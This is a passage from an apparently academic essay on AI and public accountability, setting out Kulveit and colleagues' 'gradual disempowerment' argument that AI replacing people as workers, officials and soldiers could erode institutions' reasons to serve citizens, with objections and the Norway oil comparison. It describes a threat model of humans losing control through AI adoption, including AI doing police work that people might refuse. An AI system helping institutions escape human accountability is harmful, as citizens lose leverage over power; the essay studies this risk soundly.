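Most citizens never understood how officials awarded contracts or set interest rates either, which weakens Danaher's argument as a comparison with the past. But journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians could usually study the procedure and explain it to everyone else. If nobody can do that for an algorithm, the public has lost a way to find out how decisions are made, even if most people never used it.

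Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the worry from single procedures to whole societies. Their argument doesn't need an AI system that tries to seize power. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI systems could replace people in more and more of these roles, because they would be cheaper or better.
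3. Institutions that need people less will have less reason to serve them, and people will have less means of making them do so.
4. Firms and countries that hold back will lose ground to those that don't, so the process may continue even if most people dislike it.
5. The losses could reinforce each other and become permanent.

A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages loses money if its citizens are too ill or badly educated to work. If it instead gets most of its revenue from taxing companies that employ almost nobody, it loses much less by neglecting schools and hospitals. Its citizens can still vote, but their strikes no longer threaten it, and AI systems may do the work of police officers who might once have refused to break up a protest.

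On this argument, a series of transfers could be dangerous even when each one looks reasonable. A ministry can correctly judge that software would process claims better, and an army can correctly judge that it needs fewer recruits. Neither has to consider what happens when every other institution does the same. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, judging each transfer on its own merits isn't enough, and someone also needs to monitor their combined effect.

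One reply is that people would notice and take their authority back, as Congress did with credit ratings. That example is only partly encouraging, because Congress acted only after a financial crisis, and it still had regulators and bankers who could do the work another way. Voters would also keep their formal authority, including the right to tax AI companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that this authority gives voters little power if officials no longer depend on them for anything else.

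AI could also make ordinary people more powerful. A claimant with a good AI adviser could contest a refusal she would once have accepted, and a residents' group could check a council's budget overnight. This is a strong reply as long as the systems serve their users and those users can afford them. A government or company with far more computing power could still have the advantage.

The third step is a prediction, and the evidence for it is indirect. Some governments that live on oil revenue have largely ignored their citizens, which fits the argument. But Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with good public services. It had strong institutions before it found the oil, and that order may matter. The comparison is also limited because oil paid for Norway's public services but never replaced the people who staffed its hospitals, courts and army.
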